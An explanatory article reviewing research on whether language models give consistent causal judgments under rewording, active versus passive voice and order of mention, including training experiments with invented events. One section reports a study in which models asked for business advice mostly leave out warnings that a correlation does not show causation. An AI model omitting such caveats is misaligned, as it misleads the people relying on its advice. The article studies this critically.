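# How Rewording and Word Order Change Language Models' Causal Judgments

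## Causal questions, rewording and three kinds of order

People ask large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions about cause and effect, like whether smoking causes cancer or whether a new road made traffic worse. A causal judgment is a model's answer to whether one thing causes another. Since 2023, researchers have found that these judgments can change under rewording, a change of wording intended to keep the question's meaning, and therefore its correct answer, the same. Swapping which event the sentence names first can also change the answer, even when the question still asks about the same relation. Someone who asks a question only once can't tell whether a different wording would have changed the answer.

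### One relation, four questions

Carbon dioxide from burning fuel dissolves in seawater and makes it more acidic, so CO2 emissions cause ocean acidification. The pair appears in Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, who use 276 cause-and-effect pairs from climate arguments on Reddit and X. Their study has four yes/no question templates. With this pair filled in, they read:

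| Question | Named first | Relation in question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do CO2 emissions cause ocean acidification? | emissions | emissions → acidification | yes |
| Is ocean acidification caused by CO2 emissions? | acidification | emissions → acidification | yes |
| Does ocean acidification cause CO2 emissions? | acidification | acidification → emissions | no |
| Are CO2 emissions caused by ocean acidification? | emissions | acidification → emissions | no |

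The top two questions are about the same relation and should get the same answer. The same is true of the bottom two. Within each pair, the grammar and the order of the events change, but neither change affects the chemistry.

In symbols, for any events A and B:

$$\text{cause}(A,B) \iff \text{caused-by}(B,A)$$

Let $r(q)$ stand for the relation that a question $q$ asks about, and $J(q)$ for the judge's answer. A sound judge then satisfies

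$$r(q) = r(q') \implies J(q) = J(q')$$

so the answer depends on the relation and not on the sentence. This is an invariance requirement, and it concerns agreement only. A model with a yes-bias, one that tends to answer yes whatever the question, could say yes four times here, meet the requirement perfectly and still be wrong twice.

The requirement also doesn't force the top pair and the bottom pair to have different answers. The bottom two questions present a reversed pair, with cause and effect swapped, and the right answer is normally no. But Allein and colleagues point out that the climate contains feedback loops. Melting ice makes the Earth's surface less reflective, the surface absorbs more sunlight, and the extra warmth melts more ice, so warming and melting cause each other. Even then, the active and passive versions of each question must get the same answer. A tester can therefore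 check invariance without knowing the right answer, which is useful in a field where people dispute many of the answers.

Suppose a model's training text mostly mentions emissions before acidification, and the model answers yes when a question keeps that order and no when it doesn't. Its answers are then yes, no, no, yes. Half are right, and the two answers in each pair contradict each other. The model is using a position heuristic, which means it judges causation from order of mention and ignores the relation stated. A tester who asked only the two active-voice questions would find no errors.

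### Order in time, order of mention, order of narration

Order of mention is the order in which a sentence names events, which can differ from the order in which they happen. Blything and Cain (2016), in *Children's Processing and Comprehension of Complex Sentences Containing Temporal Connectives*, illustrate the difference with "She drank the juice, before she walked in the park" and "Before she walked in the park, she drank the juice". She drinks the juice first in both, but only the first sentence mentions it first. In their experiment, 108 children aged three to seven understood such sentences most accurately when the two orders matched.

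Order of narration is the sequence in which a longer text reports events or causal links. It can differ from order of mention, as in this two-sentence story: "Cracks in the deck forced the city to close the bridge. Road salt had caused the cracks." Each sentence names its cause before its effect, but the story reports the last causal link first.

None of these orders is causation. Order in time comes closest, because an effect does not precede its cause. If the smoking came before the lung cancer, the cancer did not cause the smoking, but that alone does not show that the smoking caused the cancer. Concluding that X caused Y only because X happened before Y is the post hoc fallacy.

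In ordinary writing, the orders tend to match. Linguists use the term iconicity for the principle that a text mentions events in the order they happened. *The State-Before-Event Inference Emerges Across Tenses* (Marx, Jardón and Wittenberg, 2025) lists many studies that support it. Telling a story in the order it happened puts causes before effects, and words such as "so" and "therefore" also put the cause first.

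But many English constructions name the effect or the later event first. Diessel (2005), in *Competing motivations for the ordering of main and adverbial clauses*, found that causal clauses usually follow the main clause in spoken and written English, so the effect comes first, as in "the game stopped because it rained". "After" in mid-sentence also puts the later event first, as in "the streets flooded after the storm".

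Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) measured how often text mentions a cause before its effect. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, they took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for documents in which the two terms first appear within 50 characters of each other. The cause came first 60.77% of the time. This is a rough measure, because it counts nearby words whether or not the passage makes a causal claim. If we take it at face value, a reader who judged by order alone would do better than chance but still get the direction wrong about two times in five.

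People use the cue too, but they readily override it. Marx and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read pairs of sentences about Mary's pregnancy and marriage, then said which had happened first. They placed states ("was pregnant") before events ("got married"), whichever sentence they had read first.

### Causal graphs and stored knowledge

If the answer should depend only on the causal relation, it helps to write that relation down without a sentence, as a causal graph does. Each event or variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* defines an arrow from X to Y to mean that intervening on X changes Y, while intervening on Y does not change X. For example, cutting emissions would slow acidification, but neutralising the acid in a bay would not affect the power stations.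 The graph does not record which event a sentence mentions first, so all four questions in the table are about the same graph.

Larger graphs combine three patterns, and Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, has everyday examples of each:

- **Chain** (X → Z → Y). Exercise lowers cholesterol, which lowers the risk of a heart attack. Cholesterol is a mediator, a step through which the cause works.
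- **Fork** (X ← Z → Y). Income affects both diet and exercise, so the two go together in the data even if neither causes the other.
- **Collider** (X → Z ← Y). Diabetes and gallbladder inflammation both put people in hospital. Among inpatients, gallbladder trouble can then seem to go with milder diabetes, because few patients happen to have both a bad gallbladder and severe diabetes.

In a chain or a fork, X and Y vary together, but the association vanishes among cases that share the same value of Z. In a collider, X and Y are unrelated overall but become associated among cases that share the same value of Z. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects* notes that this difference lets researchers use data to narrow down the possible graphs. However, a chain and a fork produce the same pattern, so this kind of data cannot distinguish between them.

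With only two variables the problem is worse. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, set out why. The graph X → Y suggests splitting the joint probability one way and Y → X the other, but the two products are always equal:

$$P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(X,Y) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Both graphs fit any set of measurements equally well, and choosing between them takes an experiment, an extra assumption or someone who already knows.

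A language model facing a bare yes/no question has no measurements. It must get the causal direction from the prompt or, if the prompt doesn't state it, from stored knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. The two can conflict. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gave models short causal chains to reason over. Some chains used familiar events, sometimes rearranged or mixed with "people walking faster", and others used invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Under plain prompting, GPT-4 got 13 of 15 questions right. It made no mistakes on the six purely invented chains, and both its mistakes were on chains that included real-world vocabulary. Fifteen questions are very few, but the paper's explanation that GPT-4 brought in assumptions the prompt did not contain seems right to me.

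### From token probabilities to a yes or a no

A language model does not store a list of verdicts. Given a prompt, it computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the prompt ends with an instruction to answer yes or no, a researcher can compare the probabilities of those two tokens and take the larger as the model's judgment. What decides the matter is the margin

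$$m = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = \ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

which is positive for yes and negative for no. Say the model gives yes 0.6 and no 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens. The margin is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and any rewording that lowers it by more than that flips the answer. Models that write out their reasoning first work the same way at the last step, except that the reasoning is by then part of the text they condition on.

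Researchers measure models' causal judgments in different ways. Joshi and colleagues compare whole statements about numbered events, such as "event1 causally affects event2", instead of using yes-or-no answers. They score each statement by the probability of its final number and average over several phrasings. Zečević and colleagues used the models' written answers, automatically sorting those that began with "Yes" or "No" and labelling the rest by hand. Some answers fitted neither category. When they asked whether an earthquake would lead to a phone call from "John", a variable in a textbook example, GPT-4 replied that it had no information about John.

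A model scores each wording separately, so any agreement between wordings must come from what it learned. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, asked models how likely a causal link was and, in a separate prompt, how likely its absence was. Consistent answers would add up to 1, but the models' answers often did not.

### The dispute over causal parrots

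Interest in wording grew out of a debate about what models' correct answers show. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed existing methods on a range of causal tasks. One test used the Tübingen collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to identify which variable in each pair causes the other. Conventional methods work from measurements of the variables, whereas the language model received only their names.

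Zečević and colleagues answered that same year that language models recite causal facts from their training data. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting readings from many mountains and inferring the relation, or by reading the Wikipedia article, where someone has already written the conclusion down. Zečević and colleagues argued that language models do the second. This also explains how a system trained only on correlations in text could get causal questions right, since the text contains the results of other people's experiments. They conjectured that a model gives the correct causal answer only where its training data contained the fact and repeating it served the training objective. They conceded that proving this would require tracing the facts to their sources in the training data, which they thought nearly infeasible.

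Later work has strengthened the worry about recitation but hasn't settled the argument. Srivastava and colleagues, including Amit Sharma of the original GPT-4 paper, tested whether GPT-4 had memorized standard benchmark graphs. Given only the name of the "Cancer" dataset, it listed every variable, which reasoning about cancer can't explain. It scored zero on the same test for four graphs from recent scientific papers. A leading method for drawing graphs with a language model scored 0.93 out of 1 on "Asia", an old textbook graph about lung disease, and 0.54 on a similarly sized new one about Alzheimer's disease. Part of that gap may be because the Alzheimer's graph is harder to match, since the five experts behind it disagreed a good deal.

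Newer models do far better on the old material. Patel and colleagues found GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 near-perfect on Asia, while the other models they tested tended to claim links that are not there. But GPT-4 could already largely reproduce the Asia graph from memory, so even a perfect score on it doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or recalling. Some researchers remain sceptical, and *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) offers a formal proof that the dominant training methods cannot overcome this failure at causal discovery.

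Rewording tests are another way to check whether a model's answer rests on a causal relation or on statements it has read. If it rests on statements, and the model's recall depends on their phrasing, the model should sometimes fail when a familiar fact is phrased in an unfamiliar way. If it rests on the relation, phrasing should not matter. When a model answers two equivalent questions differently, something other than the relation changed its answer. Consistent answers are less conclusive, because a model could have memorized the fact in a form it can recall under any phrasing, and would then pass without reasoning.

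*Causal Parrots* contains an early version of such a test. Zečević and colleagues asked about every pair of variables in six small graphs, in both directions and in five wordings. The graph that GPT-3 produced changed markedly with the wording, while those from two other models of the period, Luminous and OPT, stayed fairly stable. Some of GPT-3's changes may be justified, because the five wordings do not all mean the same thing. Three ask only whether X and Y are connected ("Are X and Y causally related?") and two ask about direction ("Does X cause Y?"), so a model could correctly answer yes to one and no to the other. Testing invariance requires questions with the same meaning, such as the active and passive questions about emissions and acidification.

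## Asking the same causal question in the active and the passive voice

The four questions about emissions and acidification come from an October 2025 study in which Allein and colleagues asked nine language models about tens of thousands of causal links. They concluded that the models rely on position heuristics, a term from Joshi and colleagues. The models' answers did change with the voice of the question, often enough to matter, but it is much less clear whether order of mention was the reason.

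### The experiment

The study used 276 cause-and-effect pairs, 95 from Reddit and 181 from X. Argumentation experts picked out the pairs by hand and rewrote each event as a short noun phrase, such as "deforestation" or "nutrient loss in the soils". Allein and colleagues gave each pair to each model and asked for every causal chain that could connect the two events. One chain from excess CO2 to an increase in plant biomass, for example, runs through global warming, melting permafrost, increased nutrient availability and increased plant growth.

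Six of the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron, Mistral Nemo, Mixtral and Phi-4-mini) answer directly. The other three (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1) reason step by step before they answer. All nine came out by 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The nine models wrote 17,095 chains containing 87,355 links, where a link is one step from an event to the next. Llama 3.1 Nemotron wrote nearly a quarter of the links, and one chain by Phi-4-mini had 523.

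Then the researchers asked each model the same four yes/no questions about every link it had written, such as the step from melting permafrost to increased nutrient availability. Each prompt opened with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". This produced roughly 350,000 answers. The researchers ran each prompt once because of the computing cost.

In the active voice, the models endorsed most of the links they had generated, and the reasoning models differed little from the rest. This agreement with their own output doesn't show that the links are real. The models also endorsed around 50% of the reversed pairs. Changing the question from active to passive produced disagreement scores between 0.09 and 0.24 on the original links, which Allein and colleagues regard as reasonably consistent. The scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.51 on the reversed pairs, which they interpret as a sign of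 position heuristics.

### Two ways to count disagreement

Those scores mix two measures. Hamming distance is the flip rate, the share of links whose answer differs between the two voices. Jaccard dissimilarity is the same share after excluding links that got a no in both voices.

Let $a$ be the number of links that get a yes in both voices, $b$ the number that get a yes only in the active, $c$ the number that get a yes only in the passive, and $d$ the number that get a no in both. Then

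$$H = \frac{b+c}{a+b+c+d} \qquad\qquad J = \frac{b+c}{a+b+c}$$

Here are three imaginary models, each answering questions about ten links:

| Model | Yes in both | Active only | Passive only | No in both | Hamming | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly says yes | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Says yes half the time | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Mostly says no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

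All three change two answers in ten, but the Jaccard score more than triples as yes answers get rarer. On reversed pairs, a good model should mostly answer no, so it could look worse on Jaccard than a model that answers yes to nearly everything, even if both change answers equally often.

Allein and colleagues give a single range covering both measures, all nine models and both sets of pairs. Jaccard is never lower than Hamming on the same answers, so the top of the range must be a Jaccard score. A score of 0.51 therefore does not necessarily mean that any model changed half its answers.

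### What each strategy would look like

Suppose A causes B, but B does not cause A. The table shows how a model would answer if it followed only one strategy. "Association" means answering yes whenever two events are related, whichever one causes the other.

| Strategy | Does A cause B? | Is B caused by A? | Does B cause A? | Is A caused by B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the direction | yes | yes | no | no |
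| Yes-bias | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Association | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position heuristic | yes | no | no | yes |

None of these rows fits the results. If a model used a pure position heuristic, its answers in the two voices would differ on every link, original or reversed, and both measures would equal 1. No score on the original links exceeded 0.24. Such a model would also reject every reversed pair in the active voice, because "Does B cause A?" names the effect first, but the models tested accepted about half of them. Yes-bias and association more easily explain those acceptances, but neither would make the answers differ between voices.

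In the abstract of the version published in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources, Allein and colleagues attribute the judgments mainly to "associative pattern matching rather than genuine causal reasoning". That explanation fits the accepted reversed pairs, but a position heuristic predicts the opposite answers to passive questions about original links.

Order of mention could still be one of several influences on a model's answer. A model says yes when its margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is above zero. Suppose that naming the true cause first adds 0.4 to the margin and naming the true effect first subtracts 0.4. For an original link, stored knowledge of the direction, association and yes-bias all raise the margin, so it might start at 2. It becomes 2.4 in the active and 1.6 in the passive, so the model says yes to both. For a reversed pair, association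 raises the margin but knowledge of the direction lowers it, so it might start at 0.1. The active question names the true effect first, which lowers the margin to −0.3 and gives a no, while the passive question names the true cause first, which raises it to 0.5 and gives a yes.

A weak preference for cause-first wording could leave the answers for most original links unchanged and flip those for many reversed pairs, which roughly matches the data. But any other disturbance of a similar size would do the same, since an answer with a margin near zero is easy to flip.

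The direction of the flips would help separate the explanations. If order of mention is responsible, changing active to passive should mostly turn yes into no on original links, and no into yes on reversed pairs. If models are simply less likely to accept "caused by" than "cause", yes answers should become less common for both kinds of link. Random flips should go both ways about equally. Hamming and Jaccard don't separate these cases because both add $b$ and $c$ together, and Allein and colleagues do not report the two counts separately. Even with separate counts, isolating the effect of order would take a design that varies order or grammar without the other, because the passive changes both.

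Some of the disagreement may come from random sampling rather than the wording. If 60% of a model's sampled answers to a prompt are yes, two runs of that prompt will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If 98% are yes, they will disagree about 4% of the time. Sampling would therefore add the most disagreement on uncertain links, which are probably more common among reversed pairs. Running the active question twice would have given a baseline to subtract.

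### How much disagreement the yes-rate explains

The models said yes far less often to reversed pairs than to original links, and this alone would raise the disagreement scores. To see how much, imagine a model whose passive answers have nothing to do with its active ones, except that it says yes to the same share $p$ of questions in each voice. The probability of two yes answers is $p^2$, of exactly one yes $2p(1-p)$, and of two no answers $(1-p)^2$. Over a large number of links, the two measures come out at

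$$H_{\text{chance}} = 2p(1-p)$$

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{2-2p}{2-p}$$

| Yes-rate $p$ | Hamming from unrelated answers | Jaccard from unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A model that answers yes 90% of the time would score 0.18 on both measures even if its answers were unrelated to each other. That is well inside the range of 0.09 to 0.24 that Allein and colleagues took as evidence of reasonable consistency. A low score on the original links may therefore be weak evidence of robustness, because if a model nearly always says yes, its answers will rarely differ.

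A model that flips half as often as it would if its answers were unrelated has a flip rate of 0.09 when its yes-rate is 0.9, and 0.25 when its yes-rate is 0.5. These values match the lower ends of the two reported ranges.

The top ends can match as well, although this takes one more step because they are Jaccard scores. If both voices have yes-rate $p$ and the flip rate is $H$, then half the flips are links that got a yes only in the passive. The share of links with at least one yes is therefore $p + H/2$, and

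$$J = \frac{H}{p + H/2}$$

At a yes-rate of 0.5, a Jaccard score of 0.51 corresponds to a flip rate of 0.34. At a yes-rate of 0.8, a score of 0.24 corresponds to a flip rate of 0.22. Both flip rates are about two-thirds of the chance level, which is 0.50 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

The 0.8 and 0.9 in these calculations are guesses. Allein and colleagues report only that a majority of answers on original links were yes, and they give no yes-rates for the passive questions or for individual models. So the arithmetic shows only that the yes-rate could explain the whole rise, even if the models are no more sensitive to wording on reversed pairs than on original ones. The researchers have released their chains and links, so another team could rerun the questions and count the yes answers.

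By the same formulas, a model that accepts half the reversed pairs in each voice would have a Jaccard score of 0.67 if its active and passive answers were unrelated. No model scored above 0.51, so if the models' yes-rates were anywhere near one half, their passive answers did follow their active ones to some extent. But a flip rate of 0.34 would still be bad for the person asking, because the answer would depend on the voice of the question for about one reversed pair in three.

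### Whether the two questions mean the same thing

An active question and its passive counterpart deserve the same answer when they are about a particular event. If this beaver built that dam, then that dam was built by this beaver. We have assumed so far that the answers should always match, but they may not for statements about whole kinds of things, which linguists call generics. "Beavers build dams" is true, but "Dams are built by beavers" sounds wrong because it seems to describe dams in general, and people build many of them.

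The climate questions are generic in this way, since their noun phrases mention no time or place. For the pair "business → climate change", someone might answer yes to "Does business cause climate change?" because some businesses emit a lot of CO2. "Is climate change caused by business?" brings to mind the other contributors, such as heating homes and driving. A reader who takes "caused by" to mean "wholly or mainly caused by" could answer no without contradicting the earlier yes.

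Suppose a town has 100 house fires in a year and candles start five of them. The answer to "Do candles cause house fires?" is clearly yes, since they did so five times. The answer to "Are house fires caused by candles?" is less clear, because five were and 95 were not, and the question could be about some house fires or house fires in general. "A causes B" and "B is caused by A" are equivalent for a single arrow in a causal graph, but in everyday English they are equivalent only if both sentences leave the same amount unspecified. Asking in both voices whether A is "one of the causes" of B would remove much of the ambiguity.

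This objection applies most naturally to the original links, where an effect such as climate change has many causes. When a reversed pair is plainly false, such as acidification causing emissions, the answer should be no whether "caused by" means the main cause or any cause. Yet disagreement was higher on the reversed pairs. A strict reading of "caused by" can explain that only if many of the reversed pairs are partly true.

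Many of them may be. Allein and colleagues give the example of harm to trees and pollution. Losing forests leads to soil erosion, which washes sediment and pollutants into rivers, so harm to trees causes pollution. Air pollution also damages trees, so pollution causes harm to trees. "Pollution" means dirty water in the first case and dirty air in the second, so this isn't strictly a loop. But the word alone doesn't show which is meant, so answering yes in both directions is defensible.

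How much of the 50% acceptance rate is error therefore depends on how many of the reversed pairs are true, and the study has no labels to show this. If a fifth are true, a perfect model would accept only that fifth, so at least 30 of the 50 percentage points are mistakes, but if half are true, there may be no mistakes. Partly true reversals could also explain some of the flips. A model might accept that a weak feedback "causes" something but deny that the thing is "caused by" the feedback, if it interprets the passive as a question about the main cause.

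Asking people doesn't easily settle which links are sound either. Allein and colleagues counted a chain as intact only if the judging model answered yes to every link and no to every link reversed, with both questions asked in the active voice. For each of 18 cause-and-effect pairs, they chose two chains written by o1, one that the models largely agreed was intact and one that they largely agreed was broken. Ten master's and doctoral students in communication judged the chains, with four students on each. By majority vote, the students accepted 27 of the 36 chains, and they disagreed with the models on half, which is no better than chance.

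One of the disputed chains runs from climate change to ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, disrupted food webs, the collapse of fish populations and finally species at risk of extinction. All four students accepted this chain, but nearly all the models rejected it. The models may have been right, since CO2 acidifies the ocean directly, not through a warmer climate. Or they may have answered yes to one of the reversed links, which is enough to fail a chain. Overall, the students' agreement with one another was barely above chance, at 0.084 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

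In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, a later study of the same climate pairs, Allein and Moens (2026) chose not to use models as judges, citing the models' "unstable causal reasoning". They instead compared generated links with 1,560 cause-and-effect pairs they had extracted by hand from United Nations climate reports. A list like that would improve the voice experiment too, because the direction of its pairs has scientific backing. It couldn't label every reversed pair, since a relation missing from the list may still be real.

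### How people respond to causal wording

The wording of a causal question can be ambiguous to people as well as to models. A 2025 poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found that many Americans believed that using Tylenol, a common painkiller, increases the risk of autism. News reports often reported this as a belief that Tylenol causes autism, as Busch (2026) recounts in *Correlation or causation?*, written for Arizona State University. The two claims differ, and a team that included an Arizona State researcher wanted to know whether respondents treat them differently.

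In *Endorsement of Increased-Risk Claims About Tylenol and Autism*, Downs, Drummond Otten and Anglin (2026) analysed answers from 1,957 American adults, each randomly shown one of three wordings of the claim. The researchers expected "a mere link" to get the most agreement and "causes" the least. They found that 22.0% agreed with "a mere link", 22.4% with "increases risk" and 18.0% with "causes". Among people without a college degree, agreement with each wording was between 23.9% and 24.9%, but among graduates it was 13.0% for "causes" and 21.0% for "increases risk".

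The results do not rule out an overall effect of wording. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven percentage points or more, and the gap between "causes" and "increases risk" was 4.4 points. When they used all four answer options, from "definitely true" to "definitely false", instead of collapsing them into true and false, agreement was significantly weaker for "causes" than for "increases risk". Politics mattered far more than phrasing. Among those who saw "increases risk", 6.9% of Democrats and 46.7% of Republicans agreed.

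Downs and colleagues did not compare active and passive questions, and their three wordings differ in meaning, so an ideal respondent might well answer them differently. Many people seem to give the same answer to claims that differ, which is the opposite of the models' problem. This is a reason for caution about the passive questions, because people may not understand "caused by", or use it in writing, the way a logic textbook does. Each person also saw only one wording, so the percentages can't show how many individuals would have changed their answer.

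### Tests that found stable answers

Two other studies from 2025 appear to show that models cope well with rewording. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) took sentences stating findings from medical abstracts and had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases of each, which gave them 18,366 sentences in all. They then had seven older models classify each sentence as claiming a direct causal relation, a hedged causal relation, a correlation, or no relation. Every model's accuracy on the paraphrases was within 1.3 percentage points of its accuracy on the originals.

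But six of the seven models scored between 17.5% and 25.1%, around or below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 32.8%, though it usually gave its chosen answer a probability above 95%. Rephrasing a sentence would not lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing.

Average accuracy can also stay the same when many individual results change. Suppose a model classifies 25 of 100 sentences correctly in their original form and 25 correctly in paraphrase. If these are the same 25 sentences, rewording did no harm. But if the two sets don't overlap, rewording changed whether the model was right on 50 sentences. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the results sentence by sentence.

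There is some evidence that the rewording had an effect. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues measured entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1.39 when it spreads it evenly over four. Entropy was already close to the maximum for the Pythia models, a family of openly available research models, and it rose further on the paraphrases. The increase was statistically significant, although accuracy hardly changed. The test also measures a different skill from the climate questions, which ask whether a causal claim is true. A model can recognise that a sentence makes such a claim without judging its truth.

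*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) uses puzzles from the philosophy of causation. In a neuron diagram, imaginary neurons fire and either stimulate or block one another. In a well-known example, neuron C fires and stimulates D, which stimulates E. Neuron A fires at the same time as C and would have set off E through B, but C blocks B. Most people say that C caused E to fire. But E would have fired without C, through A and B, so the simple rule that a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened gives the wrong answer.

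Vervoort and Nikolaev described 25 neuron diagrams in words and asked chatbots whether the last neuron fires and what causes it to fire or not. They tested versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and added DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in February 2025. The chatbots answered correctly in several cases that philosophers still argue over. The researchers also describe ChatGPT's answers as "relatively stable over time", based on months of repeated testing.

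That is evidence of repeat consistency, not cross-wording consistency, because the chatbot received the same descriptions again. The descriptions also follow a fixed pattern, with conditionals such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2" that put the earlier event first. A model that depended on this order could do well on the puzzles and still fail if someone rewrote them with the effects first. The puzzles also state every connection, whereas a model asked only a short question about permafrost has to rely on stored knowledge.

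### Asking for advice instead of an evaluation

More recent models show a much larger change when the purpose of the question changes. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six business scenarios, each describing a correlation too weak to support a causal conclusion. In one, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, which might reflect the firms' size or industry rather than AI.

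Each model received each scenario in two versions, ten times per version, for 480 trials. One version asked the model to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". The other asked for advice on a management decision, suitable for presenting at a meeting. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal inference, such as a confounder (a third factor that influences both variables) or causation running the other way. Vague reservations like "please consider carefully" did not count.

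Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of responses were cautious in the academic version, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% in the advice version. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, which asked "How should we judge this?" and didn't assume that the company would go ahead. The other five scenarios asked for a recommendation or help presenting one, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious.

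The two prompts are different requests, so this isn't a pure rewording. The academic version explicitly mentions causal relationships, so it requests what the scoring rewards. A manager who asks for help with a presentation hasn't asked whether the evidence is sound. A model that omits the caveats has left its causal judgment unstated but hasn't necessarily changed it, though the omission could still mislead the manager.

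The scores may also be less reliable because Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades by hand and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for Opus's own answers to the advice prompts.

When the models then got a follow-up message, "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", between 73.3% and 100% of their revised answers were cautious. So they could find the problems in the evidence when prompted to consider causation. The experiment had no comparison message that asked the models only to reconsider, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the word "causal" and how much from being told to think again.

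## How training teaches a model to read order of mention as causation

Allein and colleagues could not say how often their models' training text mentioned permafrost before nutrients or the reverse, because the companies behind most such models do not publish that text. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by inventing the events and writing the training text themselves. They could then always mention the cause first, or always the effect, and see how a model's causal judgments changed.

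### A hundred events without content

The events are named event1 to event100, so a model has no stored knowledge about them. A program created a causal graph connecting the events and a second graph setting their order in time, with every cause before its effects. It used both graphs to generate short scenarios with sentences such as "event40 happened before event28".

The sentences in the main experiment don't mention causation. Many of them link events with no causal connection, because the program could pair events from separate causal chains. Someone who reads "event3 preceded event7" can therefore conclude only that event7 did not cause event3.

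Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, an openly available model that Meta released in 2023, on datasets of sentences about the order of events. Every sentence in one dataset named the earlier event first, as in "event3 preceded event7", while every sentence in another named the later event first, as in "event7 followed event3". Each dataset had 40,000 scenarios, 36,000 of them for training. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on new text, in this case for a little over two passes through the scenarios.

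The test covered pairs in which X really does cause Y in the hidden graph. The researchers compared three candidate claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. Each claim's score $S$ was the probability of its final event number, averaged over a set $T$ of phrasings:

$$S = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p(\text{final number of } t \mid \text{rest of } t)$$

The claim with the highest score counted as the model's judgment, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

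### Same facts, opposite judgments

The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 preferred the true claim, that X causes Y.

| Training sentences | Test names the cause first ("X causes Y") | Test names the effect first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| Cause first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Effect first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

Although the two training sets describe the same history and the two tests contain the same claim, the model chose the true causal direction only when the order of mention in the test matched the order in training.

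This follows from how language models learn, which is by predicting each token from the ones before it. Treating each event name as one token for simplicity, training on "event3 preceded event7" raises this sum:

$$\ln p(\text{event3}) + \ln p(\text{preceded} \mid \text{event3}) + \ln p(\text{event7} \mid \text{event3 preceded})$$

The last term makes event7 more likely after event3. No term makes event3 more likely after event7.

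Suppose that a model has read many such sentences. When a sentence opens with event3, the model gives event7 a probability of 0.20 at the end, whatever the verb. When a sentence opens with event7, it gives event3 only 0.01. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens in the test:

| Candidate sentence | Claimed cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| event3 causes event7 | event3 | 0.20 |
| event7 causes event3 | event7 | 0.01 |
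| event7 is caused by event3 | event3 | 0.01 |
| event3 is caused by event7 | event7 | 0.20 |

The model correctly picks the first sentence in the active voice, but in the passive it picks the last, making event7 the cause of an earlier event. Joshi and colleagues describe this result, in which a model that has read "X happens before Y" almost always predicts "X is caused by Y".

The claim that neither event caused the other can't get the highest score in this example. The researchers scored it with sentences in both orders, so its score is the average of 0.20 and 0.01, which always lies between the other two claims' scores. That would help explain why the percentages in the experiment are so close to 0 and 100.

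The model has learned which event comes first in a sentence, not that the first event is the cause. It accepts any causal claim that keeps that order, so in effect it treats the first event as the cause in the active voice and the second as the cause in the passive.

Joshi and colleagues checked that the verb was irrelevant by replacing the causal wording with phrases such as "X is related to Y". After cause-first training, the model preferred sentences with the trained order 98.14% of the time and those with the opposite order 0.92% of the time. The researchers also scored every claim in a mixture of both orders, to see whether the heuristic was masking some causal knowledge. The model then chose the true direction for 23.14% of pairs, which is below chance.

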